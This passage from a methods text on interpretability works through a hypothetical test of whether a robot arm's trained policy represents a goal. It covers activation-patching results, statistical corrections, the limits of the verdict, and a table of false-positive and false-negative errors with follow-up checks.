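For the early-layer patch, the bowl is in a new position in the patched run. The tester copies activations at the instruction's tokens, using a layer chosen on separate scenes. The arm then goes to the bowl's current position in 37 runs, compared with two for a random patch. The difference is 70 percentage points, with an interval of 53 to 81. With the same patch, the fixed-path control goes to one of the bowl's usual positions in most runs.

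This is the test's most informative result, because neither a stored path nor a fixed target position would have led the arm to the bowl's new location.

The late-layer patch sent the arm to the bowl's old position 48 times, but it did the same in both controls. As in the UR10e experiments, this shows that the network has turned its target into coordinates by those layers, but not whether it had a goal.

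The tester had planned five comparisons: three with the fixed-path control, one between the early and random patches, and one between the cross-arm probe and chance. Making several comparisons raises the chance of at least one false positive. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by five, which means using 99% intervals. The interval for the moved cup widens to 65–92%, but no conclusions change.

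### The verdict

The tests give good evidence that the trained arm's policy seeks the named object. The moved-cup test and the early-layer patch support this independently, and the blocked-route test adds evidence that the policy isn't tied to one path. But the arm went back to the old spot in 12% of the moved-cup runs, so the goal doesn't fully determine its movements. Information about which object to seek enters at an early layer, and by the last layers the network has converted it into movement coordinates.

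There is no good evidence either way on whether the same goal representation works with the second arm. The verdict also covers only one cup, one bowl and one table. A claim about cups in general would require testing many different cups, because 50 more runs with the same one would add no evidence about the others. The verdict doesn't depend on deciding whether the policy is an agent or a device with elaborate reactions.

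Readers can check a verdict like this only if the tester reports trial counts and success criteria as well as percentages. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands stated how many trials a success rate was based on. Of the 98 that gave a success criterion, no two gave the same one.

### Errors to look for

A false positive here means finding a goal representation the policy lacks, and a false negative means missing one it has. Some of the checks below come from general work on interpreting networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, which removed some false discoveries from probing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) advises varying the inputs used for a patch, because the choice of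 inputs can change the outcome.

| Error | How it shows in the data | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: the policy replays the nearest of many stored paths | The gripper closes at training positions, and S is close to 1 | Put the cup midway between training positions and beyond them, and use a smaller radius |
| False positive: the probe reads the scene or the chosen path | The fixed-path control scores as high | Hold out whole scenes, and probe a network with random weights |
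| False positive: the patch merely disrupts the policy | A random patch produces the same outcome about as often | Use several donor runs and a third object |
| False positive: related runs pass as independent | A few scenes supply most of the successes | Resample whole scenes, then collect new ones |
| False negative: the policy lacks skill with the arm | The object-seeking control fails too, or the gripper reaches the cup and fumbles | Let the policy practise other tasks with that arm, and count approaches |
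| False negative: the second arm uses a different code | A probe trained on that arm does well, but the transferred probe doesn't | Patch from one arm to the other |
| False negative: the patch comes too late | Even the object-seeking control goes to the old coordinates | Patch an earlier layer |
| False negative: there are too few scenes | The interval includes the rates of both controls | Run a new batch, with its size fixed in advance |

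For the imaginary policy, the most useful next step is to give all three policies practice with the second arm on unrelated tasks, such as pushing blocks, and then to move the cup and count approaches. If the two controls differ as much as they did with the first arm, 50 scenes will be more than enough. Smaller differences need more trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.
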